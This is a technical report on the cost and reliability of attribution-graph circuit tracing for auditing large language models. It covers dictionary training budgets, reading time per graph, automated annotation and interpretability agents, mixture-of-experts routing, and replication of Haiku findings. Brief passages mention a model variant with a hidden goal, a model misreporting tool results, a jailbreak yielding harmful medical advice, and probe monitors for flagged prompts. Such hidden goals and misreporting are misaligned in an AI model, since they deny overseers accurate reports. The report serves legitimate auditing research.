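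The same paper reports that in two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not follow the model's real computation. If they are right, the 40 decoder vectors per feature are expensive and may also make the graph misleading.

Two other approaches are further from use on a production model. Ameisen and colleagues mention methods that split the model's weights into interpretable parts, instead of its activations, but these have had only initial success at small scale. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a small transformer built so that its own neurons represent clear concepts. A developer would have to design its flagship model that way from the start.

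### The savings combined

The table applies the compatible savings to the 80-layer model. Each row adds a saving to those above it, except the last, which replaces the saving in the row before it. For sparse decoding, the table uses the measured speedup of 2.9 times rather than the theoretical 40. The third column gives the minimum number of 80-gigabyte H100s needed to hold the weights and the optimiser.

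| Design | H100-hours | H100s to hold it | What it gives up | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 30 million features | 540,000 | 750 | – | Rule fitted to Anthropic's estimates |
| Sparse decoding | 186,000 | 750 | Nothing, with a fixed number of active features | Measured on a 36-layer model |
| 10 million features, a third of the text | 21,000 | 250 | About 19% more error, probably more on rare concepts | Power law from smaller dictionaries |
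| Weakly causal crosscoder on 20 layers | 5,700 | 70 | Steps between the covered layers | Google DeepMind has trained them on 4 layers |
| Shared maps between layers, all 80 layers covered, without sparse decoding | 6,700 | 28 | Unknown | Suggested, not tested |

Per-layer transcoders with 30 million features and no sparse decoding would take about 26,000 H100-hours and 37 chips. The 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder in the third row needs a similar amount of compute but far more chips. It is not known which would give the better graph at 80 layers, but a company could find out with two training runs.

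Real runs take longer than these estimates. Without sparse decoding, the Qwen dictionary would have taken about 15 times as long as the rule predicts. With the same overrun, the third row would come to roughly 300,000 H100-hours, or about $750,000 at $2.50 an hour. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars or more to train a model can afford that for every flagship.

The largest remaining training cost is storing the decoder weights and reading them from memory. Sparse decoding skips the arithmetic for inactive features, but every feature's vectors must still stay in the chips' memory, and measured step times suggest that fetching the active ones takes longer than the arithmetic on them. Apart from training fewer features, the only ways to shrink the decoder are to skip layers, return to per-layer transcoders, or share weights between features, which nobody has shown to work on a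 large model.

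## The time it takes to read a graph

Even if a company can afford a dictionary for every flagship model, it still needs someone to read the graphs. Anthropic's researchers take an hour or two to read the graph of one output word. Suppose a model answers a million prompts a day and its developer wants to trace a single word in each answer. At an hour and a half per graph, reading them all would take about 190,000 people working eight-hour days. The realistic options are to trace a small sample of prompts or to have machines do most of the reading.

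### What Anthropic reports

Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. These times apply only to graphs where the method works, and they leave out the perturbation tests, which can take longer. The "few hours" per circuit in Anthropic's announcement may include some of that testing. The researchers also used an interface they had built themselves and warn that it takes time to learn, so a new auditor would probably be slower.

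Later papers give similar figures. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives one to two researcher-hours per graph, and *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives about two hours. Both cite Lindsey and his co-authors, so these are not independent measurements.

The success rate is even less certain. Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they say the share is hard to quantify precisely, and they judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. If failed graphs take as long to read as successful ones, each useful graph takes four to eight hours of work. A team of ten people working 40-hour weeks could then read 200 to 400 graphs a week and learn something from 50 to 100 of them.

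The Haiku case studies all come from the successful quarter of prompts, and only from those the researchers found interesting. Lindsey and colleagues call them a "biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. When the dictionary lacks a key feature, or when the important computation happens in attention, the graph explains little. Ameisen and colleagues publish a few such failures as illustrations, but these don't show how often the method fails this way. The case studies therefore show mechanisms that the method finds easily, but not how common those mechanisms are.

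The researchers also chose their own prompts, most of which were short and had one output word that settled the question, such as "Austin" or "rabbit". An auditor has to work with whatever transcript caused concern, which may be long and may have no single decisive word. The yield on such transcripts could be well below a quarter.

### Computing the graph

A machine can compute a graph much faster than a person can read it, at least for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues report that the compute required grows linearly with the number of active features and goes mostly to backward passes through the original model. Each active feature needs about one pass, which finds all the edges leading into it. Haiku's largest dictionary averages 235 active features per token, so a 100-token prompt needs up to 23,500 passes.

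The 80-layer stand-in for a flagship has 70 billion parameters. If each pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a graph of a 100-token prompt takes

$$23{,}500 \times 2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 100 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about 11 minutes on one H100 at half its peak speed. At $2.50 an hour, that is less than 50 cents. The arithmetic should be somewhat lower in practice, because the passes skip the MLPs and each starts at its feature's layer, not at the top of the model. Real chips may also run well below half speed, as they did in the dictionary training runs.

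Doubling the size of the model doubles the compute needed for each pass. The number of passes may also rise, since Haiku's dictionary has almost three times as many active features per token as the 18-layer model's. A stronger sparsity penalty can limit the number of active features.

Prompt length matters more. A prompt ten times as long has ten times as many active features, and each pass covers ten times as many tokens, so the graph takes about a hundred times as much compute. For a 10,000-token transcript, which an agent can easily produce, a full graph on the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1,800 H100-hours.

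Researchers avoid this by computing only part of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues start from the output word, estimate which features influence it most, and compute the inputs to those features first. They repeat this until they have explored a target number of features, and count the unexplored ones as errors. Hanna and Ameisen stop at 7,500 features, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes keeping the 4,096 most influential. With a limit of 7,500, the long transcript would take about six H100-hours, but the graph would cover only about 0.3% of the active features, and nobody could be sure the estimate had picked the right ones.

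### How much a reader can skip

Pruning makes a graph quicker to read but leaves more of the computation unexplained. In the example about the invented security group, the 236-node graph had a completeness score of 0.87, counting the removed nodes as errors. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. If the 55-node graph takes one to two hours to read and reading time is proportional to the number of nodes, the 236-node graph would take four to nine hours. That prompt was only a few words long. Ameisen and colleagues say that pruned graphs often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

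People also skip most of the features that pruning leaves. For the Dallas prompt on Gemma 2 2B, Birardi and Paulo counted 1,182 features above their own influence threshold. A person who annotated a graph of the same prompt on Neuronpedia used 21 of them, in five groups. Those 21 were enough to show the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, but only 30% of the influence from prompt to output passed entirely through them.

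### Automating the grouping

Readers of a graph spend much of their time labelling features and grouping those that play the same role. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, by the similarity of their decoder vectors or by their connections in the graph. No method produced all the groupings they needed, and they generally found human labels more reliable than machine ones. Others have since done better, though on small open models.

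Birardi published the first version of probe prompting in November 2025. A language model writes four or five new prompts similar to the original, and software records where each feature is most active on them. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role and a name. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph seemed to respond to the word "is". On the new prompts it was active on several small words, each just before "capital", so the rules labelled it as promoting "capital".

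To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma name the wrong capital by suppressing one state's features and strengthening another's. They tried to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to Texas's capital, "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the groups a person had made, and none with random features. But the human groups covered only the Texas side of each swap, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs.

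Swaps between all pairs of states worked 73% of the time, but swaps between painters worked only 19%. The researchers counted a swap as successful if any of several combinations of groups and strengths worked, although they gave the random features similar chances. Processing one graph took 14 to 24 minutes on a modest GPU. All the prompts asked for a fact that takes two steps to recall, so the test provides little evidence about refusals or deception.

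Patel and colleagues use a simpler method, in which a language model, GPT-5 mini, sorts the features into groups based on a short description of each. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features that were in the graph, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features.

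In tests on 15 graphs, scored by a language model, the method's groups were also as easy to interpret as those made by people. Those tests give higher scores to groups of features with similar descriptions, which is how the method forms its groups. A person may group features that look different but feed the same later step. The method can't do this because it ignores edges, layers and token positions. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found.

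*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does use the connections. For each neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it measures which words in the prompt activate the neuron and which output words the neuron promotes, then groups neurons with similar patterns. One language model describes each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the description alone. On the capitals task, the generated descriptions predicted effects on the output better than human labels did (an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65) and predicted the influence of the prompt about equally well. The comparison somewhat favours the generated descriptions, because the software keeps whichever of them scores best.

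The same software found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that made Llama give harmful medical advice, and the researchers could steer the model with those groups. This task is closer to an audit than tracing how a model recalls state capitals, although a person still had to choose the number of groups.

### Agents that test their own explanations

Someone still has to test whether the grouped graph describes the real model. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave this work to language-model agents. An agent examines one component of a circuit, proposes what the component does, writes code to intervene on it, and revises the proposal if the result contradicts it.

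Khan and colleagues tested the agents on 84 small transformers trained to carry out known programs, so they could check the agents' answers. The best agent chose the correct role out of five for 79% of the components, while always guessing the most common role would have scored 44%. Agents usually started with reasonable hypotheses and failed later, when they planned incomplete tests or wrote code that crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On an arithmetic circuit in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of 10 components correctly.

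These components were whole attention heads and MLP layers, and the researchers had told the agents which ones mattered. An agent testing an attribution graph would have to decide which of dozens of groups of features were worth checking.

Testing agents on published circuits may also make them look better than they are. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explain six circuits that people had already studied. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, but did no better than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked for an immediate answer. The researchers also found evidence that the model remembered at least one of the published circuits. Such memory would not help an agent on a new and unpublished model.

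The human explanations were not always a reliable standard either. Earlier researchers described one attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

### Tracing only the prompts that a monitor flags

A developer might not need to trace ordinary conversations at all. It could run cheap monitors such as probes on everything, and save graphs for the few conversations they flag. Suppose a harmful mechanism operates in a share $p$ of the prompts that auditors trace, and a share $y$ of graphs is readable. To have a 95% chance of seeing the mechanism at least once, they need about

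$$n \approx \frac{3}{p\,y}$$

graphs. If the mechanism operates in one prompt in a thousand and a quarter of graphs are readable, a random sample would have to include 12,000 graphs. Reading them would take 12,000 to 24,000 hours, or roughly 6 to 12 years of one person's work. If a monitor flags prompts so well that the mechanism operates in one in ten of them, 120 graphs are enough, and one person could read them in three to six weeks. The real numbers would be higher, because a readable graph can still leave out the mechanism.

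In Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, automated tests similarly found the misreported tool results, and researchers then used a graph to examine one of them. An hour or two per graph is little time to spend investigating a known problem.

The argument is weaker for problems that nobody suspects, since a probe detects only what someone thought to label. In the Haiku variant with the hidden goal, the features for reward-model flaws were active even in harmless conversations. A monitor for harmful requests would probably not have flagged those conversations.

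Flagged prompts may also be harder to trace. A monitor should flag the malware request in scrambled capitals, for example, but the nodes on its scrambled words were almost all error nodes. If only one flagged prompt in twenty gave a readable graph, the auditors would need 600 graphs instead of 120.

Automated reading could make random sampling affordable again. Each graph would take 60 cents of language model use and 11 minutes of H100 time, so 12,000 graphs would cost about $13,000, far less than training the dictionary. Patel and colleagues tried this on a small scale, tracing Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia. They had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each annotated graph was and read only the top 10 themselves. Two were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active on "the highway begins to follow the North", before any mention of water, and Gemma went on to write "Fork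 of the Flathead River".

Patel and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and they did not measure how many interesting graphs GPT-5.4 missed among the other 990. That number matters more to an auditor than the cost. Researchers could estimate it on a model with a planted goal by tracing a thousand ordinary prompts and counting how many of the graphs that show the goal reach a human reader.

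## Mixture-of-experts and other features of frontier architectures

The estimates so far assume that every token in a layer passes through the same MLP, which isn't true of many of the largest open-weight models of 2026. Mistral Large 4, for example, is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model that has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 49 billion of them, or 5%, on any one token. This design lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token. Anthropic hasn't published the architecture of its models, so outsiders don't know whether the Opus 4.6 graphs already describe an MoE model.

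### How the router picks experts

Where a dense layer has one large MLP, an MoE layer has many small ones, called experts, and a router that decides which of them process each token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the steps:

1. The router multiplies the residual stream $x$ by a matrix $W_r$, which gives one score $s_i$ for each expert.
2. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $g_i$ that add up to 1.
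3. The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest weights and skips the rest.
4. The layer adds up the outputs of the kept experts, each multiplied by its weight.

In symbols, with $T$ for the set of kept experts and $E_i(x)$ for the output of expert $i$:

$$s = W_r\, x, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Each of its 48 layers has 128 experts and uses 8 of them per token, rescaling their routing weights so that they add up to 1 again. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token, a design that *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) takes from DeepSeek-V3.

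An MoE layer adds its output to the residual stream just as a dense layer does. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that splitting the stream into each layer's contribution remains exact on two MoE models, apart from rounding error. Analyses of the MLP's internals do not carry over to MoE models, because the experts in use change from token to token. Methods that read only the residual stream, such as the J-lens or Anthropic's crosscoders, therefore have less trouble with MoE models than transcoders do.

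### A switch that frozen routing misses

Suppose a layer's router keeps one of two experts. Expert A scores 2.0 and expert B scores 1.8, so the router keeps A. A feature from an earlier layer contributes 0.3 of A's 2.0. A raises the score of the word "Austin" by 4, and 0.5 of that comes from the same feature. B would have raised it by 1.

If a researcher fixes the router's choice, as circuit tracing does with attention patterns, the graph contains expert A but not expert B. According to that graph, removing the feature lowers A's contribution from 4 to 3.5. In the real model, removing the feature lowers A's routing score to 1.7, so the router switches to B and the contribution falls to 1. The true effect is 3, six times the predicted 0.5.

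Including the router in the gradient calculation wouldn't fix this. When the router keeps one expert and rescales its weight to 1, a small change in its score has no effect, so the derivative is zero. When the router keeps eight, the derivative captures how their weights shift, but not what happens when a ninth expert replaces one of them.

The researcher could still find out that the feature decides the choice. A's lead over B, its margin, is 0.2, and because each routing score is a matrix row times the residual stream, the margin is also linear in the residual stream:

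$$s_A - s_B = (w_A - w_B) \cdot x$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two experts' rows of $W_r$. The researcher can treat the margin as an extra target node and compute the edges into it, as they would for an output word. The feature's edge is 0.3, which is more than the margin, so removing the feature switches the expert. For a 100-token prompt on a 48-layer model, tracing only the closest margin at each layer and position would take 4,800 backward passes, about a fifth of the 23,500 estimated earlier for a graph with Haiku's number of active features. But it would miss some switches, since one switch changes the scores in later layers.

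Attention scores are harder to explain than routing scores. An attention score is a dot product between vectors from two positions, so explaining it requires pairs of features, while a routing score depends on only one position. But attention weights change gradually, so holding them fixed is a reasonable approximation for small perturbations, whereas a routing choice stays the same until an unselected expert's score overtakes a selected one's, and then changes abruptly.

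In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) gave each router a small extra memory that the experts can't read, to make routing easier to trace. They could then split the memory's effect on any routing margin exactly into contributions from earlier layers. When they removed the memory's input to the router, the selected pair of experts changed in 87.6% of decisions in one family of models and 69.9% in the other. More than 90% of the memory's contribution came from older writes, so the reasons for a routing choice may lie many layers back. This method accounts only for the memory's share of the routing, and a developer would have to add the memory to a model before training.

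### How much the switches matter

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested something close to the toy example on two real models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. On 158 multiple-choice questions, they replaced experts the router had picked with ones it had not, in up to three layers at the last position of the prompt. They then compared the change in the gap between two candidate answers' scores with the change predicted from derivatives.

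On 24 of the questions, the best derivative method in the comparison had an average error of 0.055 on Qwen and 0.122 on Gemma. Making later layers keep their original experts reduced the errors to 0.0002 and 0.0014, so nearly all the error came from later layers switching experts. Calculating the derivatives at 20 points between the original and the edited model instead of 5 hardly helped.

The interventions still had over 90% of their average effect when later experts were held fixed. A frozen-routing graph may therefore get the average effect size roughly right but still be wrong about particular features. Errors in ranking matter more than errors in average size to a researcher who uses graphs to choose what to test. Xu and colleagues used each method to pick the five most influential of 32 combinations of replacements. On Qwen, the derivative method found 3.17 of the true five on average,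 and a predictor that estimates the later switches found 3.96. On Gemma, the improvement was smaller and within the margin of error.

The predictor currently takes more computation than running the edited model, so an auditor may as well run the model. The experiment also replaced whole experts, while circuit tracing usually suppresses features, which may switch experts less often. Either way, a perturbation test on an MoE model should let the routing change. If the researcher fixes the routing in both the graph and the test, the test can agree with the graph even when both are wrong.

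### One transcoder for the whole layer

A researcher can train a transcoder on an MoE layer as if it were an ordinary MLP, using the layer's input and output. The data needed per token and the training compute per feature are the same as for a dense layer of the same width.

This approach doesn't require the researcher to freeze the routing, because the features imitate the router and the experts together. In the toy example, a feature could learn to be active only when A would win, so it would switch off when the researcher removed the 0.3. But a feature has a single threshold, and the router keeps or drops each of 128 experts by comparing it with many others, so features can only approximate the switch. The error terms also stay at the values recorded while the model was using A, even after it has switched to B.

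*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes an experiment on one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The layer has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, each with 512 neurons, for a total of 131,584 neurons. A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features, about two per neuron, so Shabalin and Piotrowski expected a perfect one to learn little beyond copies of the neurons. Their transcoder had matching features for only 25.6% of the neurons. Initializing the features from the neurons' own directions raised this to 44.0%. They don't expect a transcoder to have any real advantage here unless it has far more features than the layer has neurons.

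That could require a very large dictionary. Google DeepMind's transcoders for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 have about 26 features per neuron. At that ratio, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would need about 135 million features, more than four times as many as the largest Haiku dictionary. But an MoE model may need fewer features per neuron, because its neurons may be easier to interpret than those of a dense model.

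A whole-layer transcoder also hides which experts did the work. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, recover this information for sparse autoencoders. They trained SAEs with about a million features each on the outputs of layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since the output is a weighted sum over experts, and an SAE's encoder multiplies that output by a matrix, the activation of each active feature $i$ splits exactly into one term per kept expert:

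$$f_i = \sum_{j \in T} g_j\,(W_{enc,i} \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

Here $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$ and $b_i$ is a constant. At layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions on average, although the highest routing weight averaged only 23%. In each of the three layers, more than half of the features had exactly one main expert.

A transcoder feature reads the layer's input, not its output, so this sum can't show which experts the feature stands for. An SAE on the output shows which experts produced a concept, but not which features in the layer's input led to it. A researcher could train both on a few important layers and compare them.

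### One transcoder for each expert

An expert is a small MLP, so each one could have its own transcoder. Every feature in the graph would then belong to a known expert, but each transcoder could learn only from the tokens that the router sends to its expert. The table shows how many of a billion input tokens the average expert would receive.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Kept per token | Tokens per expert, on average |
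| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 250 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 63 million |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | 63 million |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 31 million |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 512 | 10 | 20 million |

A billion tokens may be enough even for the models with many experts, because each dictionary can be small. At 26 features per neuron, an expert with 512 neurons needs about 13,000 features, which would take about 7 million tokens to train at Anthropic's 500 to 600 tokens per feature. However, experts that the router rarely picks would get fewer tokens than average, and an auditor may care most about the unusual text they process. The number of dictionaries is also a burden, since Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would need more than 10,000.

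These transcoders would represent a concept more than once if several experts process it. Zhuo and colleagues found that 23% to 36% of features, depending on the layer, had two main experts. These features would probably appear in two dictionaries. The overlap was otherwise small, and well over a third of all pairs of experts shared no features.

The larger disadvantage is that combining these transcoders into a graph requires fixing which experts the router keeps and how much weight each gets. The graph therefore has the full blind spot of the toy example, unless the researcher also traces the margins. No published experiment seems to have built a graph this way.

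### The experts or their neurons as units

A researcher can treat each expert as a node and label it from the texts it processes, without training anything new. How well this works depends on whether each expert has a single function, and researchers disagree about that.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts are good units for interpreting a model. They measured how well single neurons in 12 models could detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of code. Neurons in MoE experts did consistently better than neurons in dense models, and their advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. They then used a language model to label hundreds of experts, which they describe as specialists in narrow tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

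The test compared the best neuron found in each model, so an MoE model may have an advantage because it has many more neurons to choose from than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Herbst and colleagues partly address this by comparing OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters in total, with the dense 7-billion-parameter OLMo, and OLMoE still did better.

Lasy and colleagues conclude that each expert handles many unrelated things. For every expert in a layer of gpt-oss-20b, an MoE model from OpenAI, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would pick it and grouped them by meaning. The features would fall into one group if the expert had a single subject, and into about 17 if they were random. The average was 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE.

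The two results are compatible, because a neuron can respond to one concept while the expert it belongs to contains neurons for many. Zhuo and colleagues' figures for layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B imply that an expert is a main contributor to about 9,000 features on average. Some of these sets have a clear theme, such as Java code or geography and weather, but a node labelled "Java expert" wouldn't show which of the 9,000 mattered on a given prompt, so it is too coarse to answer a question like where the model got the number 491.

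*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) argues that the sequence of experts a token passes through is easier to interpret than any single expert, and shows that a colon takes different paths depending on its grammatical role. In a small research model described in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the word "bank" went to almost entirely different experts in "muddy river bank" and "the central bank". Paths may help researchers see that a model treats two uses of a word differently, but they don't show what it computed about either use.

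Neurons are a finer unit and also need no training data. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that the neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B matched particular two-word phrases in 20.1% of cases, far more often than those of dense models. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built neuron graphs of this model for 23 short prompts covering facts, code, arithmetic and other languages. In each layer, one or two routed experts usually carried most of the influence that passed through all the routed experts, which would make a graph easier to read.

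But in most layers, the routed experts together had less influence than the single shared expert. In the last five layers, pruning removed every neuron that belonged to a routed expert. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that routed experts may matter less in some layers, or that the method used to compute the graphs may undercount their influence. If the graphs leave out the routers' choices, we should expect undercounting, since most of the feature's effect in the toy example came from the choice of expert.

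### What researchers have traced so far

These neuron graphs are preliminary, and they are among the few published attribution graphs of any MoE model. Nobody appears to have published an attribution graph with features covering every layer of a large MoE model such as Mistral Large 4. Outsiders can at least use circuit-tracer to draw graphs for one small MoE model, gpt-oss-20b.

Researchers have more dictionaries for interpreting the activations of MoE models than for tracing their circuits. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs for every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with up to 128,000 features per layer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists them as covering only the residual stream, with no transcoders. Features like these can predict routing, as Lasy and colleagues show, but researchers can't build an attribution graph from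 them alone.

### Attention, residual streams and low precision

Other changes to the transformer interfere less with circuit tracing. Linear attribution works for any component that computes a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, as long as the researcher can record the weights and hold them fixed. The judgements below follow from that condition and, except for those on image input, have little experimental support.

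Sparse attention lets each position attend to only some of the earlier ones, which saves computation on long texts. Once the pattern is held fixed, it is an ordinary attention pattern with many zeros, so attribution works as before. But if the model selects positions by score, removing a feature can make the model attend to a position that the graph leaves out, much as it can change which experts are used.

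Linear attention never computes a full pattern. The model keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token, but in the simplest version its output $o_t$ at position $t$ is still a weighted sum:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the information stored at position $i$, and the product of $q_t$ and $k_i$ determines how much position $t$ draws on it. If the researcher fixes $q$ and $k$ at their recorded values, the output is linear in $v$. Versions that gradually reduce the weight of older text multiply each term by further factors, which the researcher can also fix. Tracing a hybrid model, which alternates linear and ordinary attention, therefore requires changes to the tracing software but not a new method.

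Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Each layer reads a weighted mix of the streams, writes its result back to all of them in different proportions, and mixes the streams with one another:

$$X^{\ell+1} = M^{\ell} X^{\ell} + b^{\ell} f^{\ell}\left(a^{\ell} X^{\ell}\right)$$

The rows of $X^{\ell}$ are the streams, $f^{\ell}$ is the layer, and $a^{\ell}$, $b^{\ell}$ and $M^{\ell}$ hold the weights for reading from, writing to and mixing the streams. If these weights are constants, they become part of the matrix $J$ that carries one feature's effect to the next. If they depend on the input, the researcher has to hold them constant for each prompt.

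With hyper-connections, each MLP still has one input and one output, so a transcoder stays the same size, but a crosscoder has to reconstruct every stream. With four streams, its vectors would be four times as long, and the estimate for a crosscoder covering every layer of the 80-layer model would rise from 540,000 to about 2.2 million H100-hours. Developers who adopt hyper-connections may therefore prefer transcoders to the crosscoders Anthropic used for Opus 4.6.

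Linear attribution still works when a model's weights are stored at low precision. A developer may round the weights to fewer bits to serve the model more cheaply, but the layers still multiply by fixed matrices, and the error terms account for small rounding errors in the activations. A dictionary trained on the full-precision model may fit the rounded one slightly less well, so researchers should check its error on the version that customers use.

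Rounding matters more in MoE models because it can change which expert is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. Rounding the two scores in the toy example changes the margin from 0.2 to about 0.203, so the choice stays the same, but two scores 0.003 apart could round to the same number. Xu and colleagues obtained their main results with 32-bit numbers and report that their predictor gained less in earlier measurements with bfloat16. Models usually run at 16 bits or fewer, so the main results may not transfer fully to a model in use.

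### Image input

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, published in February 2026, has the best evidence on image input. Gemma 3 4B has a separate vision encoder that turns an image into 256 tokens, which the language model processes alongside the text. The study's graphs treat these tokens as starting points, like the words of a prompt. Image tokens can attend to each other in both directions, while text tokens attend only to earlier positions. The graph still has no loops because each layer feeds only later ones, so attribution within the language model works as it does for text-only prompts.

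The researchers trained per-layer transcoders on text, captioned photographs and questions about images, which took about 60 hours on eight H100 chips. These transcoders explained more of the variance than ones trained on text alone, especially in the middle layers, but the comparison is rough because each set was tested on the type of data it was trained on.

Images make the graphs much larger. A single image has over 400,000 active features (48 per token in each of 34 layers), and the graph includes at most 7,500 of them. A graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100, compared with a minute or two for a text prompt on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3. Collecting the images and texts that activate about 1,000 features took another 20 H100-hours. The researchers often found many near-duplicate visual features in one graph, which they attribute partly to per-layer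 transcoders.

They tested the graphs by perturbing features. When they suppressed the Mars features on a picture of Mars and activated Earth features, the later features and the answer changed to match Earth. But they ran these tests on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, not on the original, and judged the results by inspection. This makes the tests weaker evidence than the ones on Haiku.

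The graph does not include the vision encoder. Gemma can describe a hand with six fingers as having five, and the researchers trace this partly to features for hands that promote "five" over the number the model could have counted. They also suspect that the encoder emphasises the general idea of a hand before passing anything to the language model. Testing that would require tracing the encoder. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts transcoders to FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that generates images, which suggests this may be possible.

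## Whether the Haiku findings recur in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Anthropic's findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku come from one model and one private dictionary, so any of them could be specific to that model or dictionary unless the same mechanisms appear in open models from other companies. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues write that replications on open models have reproduced many of the Haiku findings. This holds for two-step recall, but most attempts to find Haiku's rhyme planning in small models have failed. For refusals and known names, the best evidence comes from methods other than circuit tracing.

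### Two-step recall

Hanna and colleagues found the intermediate Texas step in Gemma 2 2B and changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", but they tested only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Gemma's graph also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so Gemma, like Haiku, seems to combine reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

Birardi and Paulo provide much broader evidence from the same model, with swaps between all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. Swapping the labelled features produced the intended capital in 73% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer. The researchers let attention respond to the change, so the graph's own weights did not guarantee the result. They also tested other two-step questions. Swaps between fictional characters, where the model has to name the author of the book, worked in 78% of 90 cases.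 Swaps between products, where it has to name the company's founder, worked in 42% of 132 cases.

Some of these swaps don't test the intermediate step, though. A swap of any combination of the city, state and capital features could count as a success, and strengthening the features that make Gemma output "Austin" could produce that answer even if Gemma never represented Texas. The runs include swaps of the state features alone, and their success rate would be better evidence for two-step reasoning than the headline figure.

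Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked as targets. Some of these failures probably occurred because Gemma often doesn't give those states' capitals as its top answer even without an intervention.

The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found without transcoders also include a step from city to state, so that step is unlikely to be an artefact of the transcoders.

### Rhyme planning in Qwen-3

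Haiku chose candidate rhymes at the line break and then built the line towards one of them. Hanna and Ameisen treat these as two abilities. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words before that one. A model plans forward but not backward if it stores only the sound it has to rhyme with.

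A 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model wrote 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics, and five smaller Qwen-3 models were asked to write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. For up to 100 successful couplets per model, the rhyming word was then traced back through per-layer transcoders.

The graphs for the larger models showed a different mechanism from Haiku's. When Qwen starts the second line, there is little sign that it has already chosen a rhyming word. Towards the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and make the model attend to the end of the first line. There it picks up features for the rhyme sound, which then promote words with that sound.

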